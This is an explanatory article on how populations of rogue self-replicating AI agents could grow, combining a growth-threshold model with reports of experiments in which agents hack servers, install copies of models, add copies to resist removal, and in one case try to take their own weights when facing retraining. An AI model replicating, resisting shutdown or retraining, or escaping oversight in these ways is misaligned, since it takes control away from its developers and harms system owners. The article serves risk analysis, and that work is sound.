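Only the last row resembles the cane toad case. The other two rows partly reverse the biological pattern, because the open route produces many tiny introductions and the closed route produces a few large ones. Which route is more dangerous depends on whether agents do better in groups.

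### When a population of agents grows

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a standard population growth equation to AI. They count each active AI system that can help add more systems as one member of the population. A hijacked server doesn't count until such a system is running on it, and a controlling agent and its subagents together count as one.

A population of agents can grow if its members use stolen login keys to run more agents on a hosted model, install an open-weight model on a hijacked machine, copy a closed model's weights to an outside server, or recruit agents that are already running. It loses members when they use up their computing budget, lose access to a machine, or get caught and shut down.

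The equation divides time into rounds, each long enough for one attempt to add agents. It uses four quantities:

- N is the number of agents.
- q is the chance that an agent working alone succeeds in an attempt.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a success adds for each agent taking part.
- μ (mu) is the share of agents lost in each round.

If every agent works alone, N agents gain κqN members a round and lose μN:

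change in N per round = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ, and otherwise shrinks. N multiplies both the gains and the losses, so a population of a thousand agents shrinks at the same proportional rate as a population of ten. The marbled crayfish is a rough biological parallel, because females clone themselves and a single one can found a population if conditions suit it.

Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that all N agents work together on one attempt, whose chance of success, p(N), rises with their number:

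change in N per round = N(κp(N) − μ)

The threshold is still μ/κ, but a group can now cross it by being larger, without any individual agent becoming more capable. The group shrinks below a critical size and grows above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

To estimate how fast p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth multiplies the work by a fixed factor and turns a fixed fraction of the remaining failures into successes. If N agents do N times the useful work of one, then

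p(N) = 1 − (1 − p(1)) · N^(−β)

where β (beta) measures how much the agents gain from collaboration. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If one agent succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and β is 0.05, then p(N) = 1 − 0.95 · N^(−0.05). p(N) reaches the threshold when N^0.05 = 0.95/0.8 = 1.1875, so the critical size is 1.1875^20, or about 31.

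| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected gain per round | Expected loss per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3% | 0.8 | 1.0 | Dies out |
| 31 | 20.0% | 3.1 | 3.1 | Stays about level |
| 50 | 21.9% | 5.5 | 5.0 | Grows |

The critical size is very sensitive to these numbers. If defenders found and removed agents twice as fast, so that μ was 0.2, the critical size would rise from 31 to about 9,800. If μ were 0.5 or more, no group of any size could grow. If a single agent succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts instead of 5, the critical size would fall to about 11.

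The value of β matters just as much, and there is little evidence about it. Crawley and Tanaka fitted the formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents exploiting known software flaws. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent could do. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the lower value gives a critical size of about 970 and the higher value about 12. Each fit rests on only three data points, and the agents were not trying to add members to a population.

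A safety test could therefore miss the threshold. In another invented case, Crawley and Tanaka suppose a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that they would shrink, although any group larger than about 463 would grow. OpenAI's published cyber results stop at 16 agents, but the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

### Assumptions that could change the result

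The most important assumption is that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense if a break-in opens a large data centre where every member can start copies, but less sense if it yields one server. If each success in the worked example added five agents regardless of how many took part, a group of 50 would gain about one agent a round and lose five, so it would shrink to about seven. The equation also assumes that the agents don't run short of machines to hijack.

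The share of agents lost may not stay fixed either. A larger group's activity is easier to notice, as it was when OpenAI's agents brought down a server in July. As long as a group depends on a hosted model, the developer can also shut down all of its agents at once, whatever its size.

Agents in large groups can also hinder one another. Crawley and Tanaka examine this possibility using the numbers that gave a critical size of 463. If agents duplicate some work, the critical size might rise to about 1,700. If all agents must report through one channel with a fixed capacity, adding agents eventually stops helping, and for low values of β no group can grow. If crowding does substantial damage and the agents can't split into smaller teams, only groups of between about 760 and 2,600 agents grow.

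The equation describes averages, so it leaves out chance. The 50 agents in the worked example make one joint attempt a round, which usually fails. Five failures in a row would bring them below 31, which would happen about three times in ten. A group above the critical size can therefore still die out, and one below it can survive by chance. The bird releases don't show a strict threshold either, since more than a quarter of the smallest ones succeeded.

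Finally, the equation assumes that every agent tries to add more agents, but at least one of OpenAI's agents declined to join the July attack.

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy, and say that it doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, measure how the group's abilities change, and repeat the measurements for each new model. This is sensible, but it requires putting hundreds of agents with hacking skills into a test environment, and the breakouts of 2026 came from test environments. The tests would also be of little use for estimating μ, which depends on how quickly real system owners notice an intruder.

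### Experiments on self-replication

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an agent would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining model weights, renting computers and staying on them. The tests ran in isolation, with simulated versions of some outside services. An agent that fails them probably can't replicate itself, but one that passes might still be unable to combine the skills.

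The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it. The institute thought such models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions and had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to do so.

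Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how agents behave when something keeps shutting them down. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, put agents in charge of their own service on a cluster of computers and told them to keep it available while an automatic process kept removing copies of it. The instructions did not mention replication. Of 21 model variants, 18 started extra copies in at least some runs. The task required setting up a separate service that the process would not touch, and only 7 variants ever did this. The others mostly kept adding copies where the process was removing them. In terms of the growth equation, they could add members but could not reduce their losses. The agents had permission to manage the cluster, so none of the copies was uncontrolled.

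The most complete experiment came in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single instruction to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model and its agent software there. The agent had to find the server's weakness by itself. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
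|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed, 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 (closed, 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |

Some of these rates are higher because they leave out refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and succeeded in about 7 per cent of all 124. But users can remove refusals from an open model, and newer models are probably better at the task.

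The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. This was a single chain, set up in advance. In tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the model both copied itself and started the next attack in 2 of 32 runs.

The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, the right hardware and a stored login that few real websites would expose. The agent also knew the target's address. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

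### Hardware, money and detection

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. It found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale, partly because they could earn money from existing kinds of online fraud and spread their computing over many hidden sites. The UK institute's more reassuring judgement is compatible with this, because it concerned the models of 2025, whereas METR asked what could stop more capable ones.

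Hardware still limits where an agent can run. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two high-end graphics processors, which few servers reachable from the internet have. Qwen3.6-27B needed only one, and Air and colleagues expect such models to fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

An agent can rent a machine instead of hijacking one, but then it needs an income. At the prices Air and colleagues give, one suitable processor costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. The pair that the larger model needs costs about $3,600 to $5,800 a month. Many attempts by agents to earn money had failed by March 2026. An agent that turns to fraud gives the payment company a reason to close its account.

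A hijacked machine costs the agent nothing, but its owner may notice a large file transfer or heavy processor use. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while their agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy.

These figures allow a rough calculation with the growth equation for agents working alone. Suppose that half the copies disappear every ten days and that each success adds one copy. If an attempt takes an hour, only about 0.3 per cent of copies disappear per attempt, and the population grows if one attempt in 350 succeeds. But if the agent needs a week to find each suitable server, about 38 per cent disappear per attempt, so roughly that share of attempts must succeed to replace them. No open model in the experiment succeeded that often, even against easy targets. The time needed to find a target, which nobody has measured, may therefore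 matter more than the time needed to make a copy.

### Downloadable weights and closed weights

An agent that runs on published weights needs only a machine, because it can download the weights once it gets there. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent chose to download the model from Hugging Face onto the new server without anyone suggesting it. Just as weeds can grow back from seeds left in the soil after a field is cleared, another agent could start from the published weights after every running copy is deleted.

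These agents usually start alone, so the relevant threshold is the one for independent attempts. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, so more of them may cross that threshold each year unless defenders also get faster. Abandoned agents could form a larger group if they had a way to find one another, such as a public message board.

An agent that runs on closed weights first has to steal them from a company that guards them, then find hardware to run what is usually a much larger model. It only has to succeed once, because every later copy can come from the stolen file. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues recount, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that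 training. The setting was artificial, and the result is better evidence of willingness than of ability.

According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI no longer uses self-replication to decide whether to release a model, and Anthropic dropped it from the abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

A closed-model agent can also avoid the theft by installing an open model elsewhere, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 81 per cent of runs. The developer could switch off Opus but not the new agent. However, the new agent has only the abilities of its own model, so unlike a mink's offspring, it is weaker than its parent. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs. But a closed deployment can involve hundreds of agents, and if each installed one open-weight copy before the developer noticed, the copies could be above the critical size from the start.
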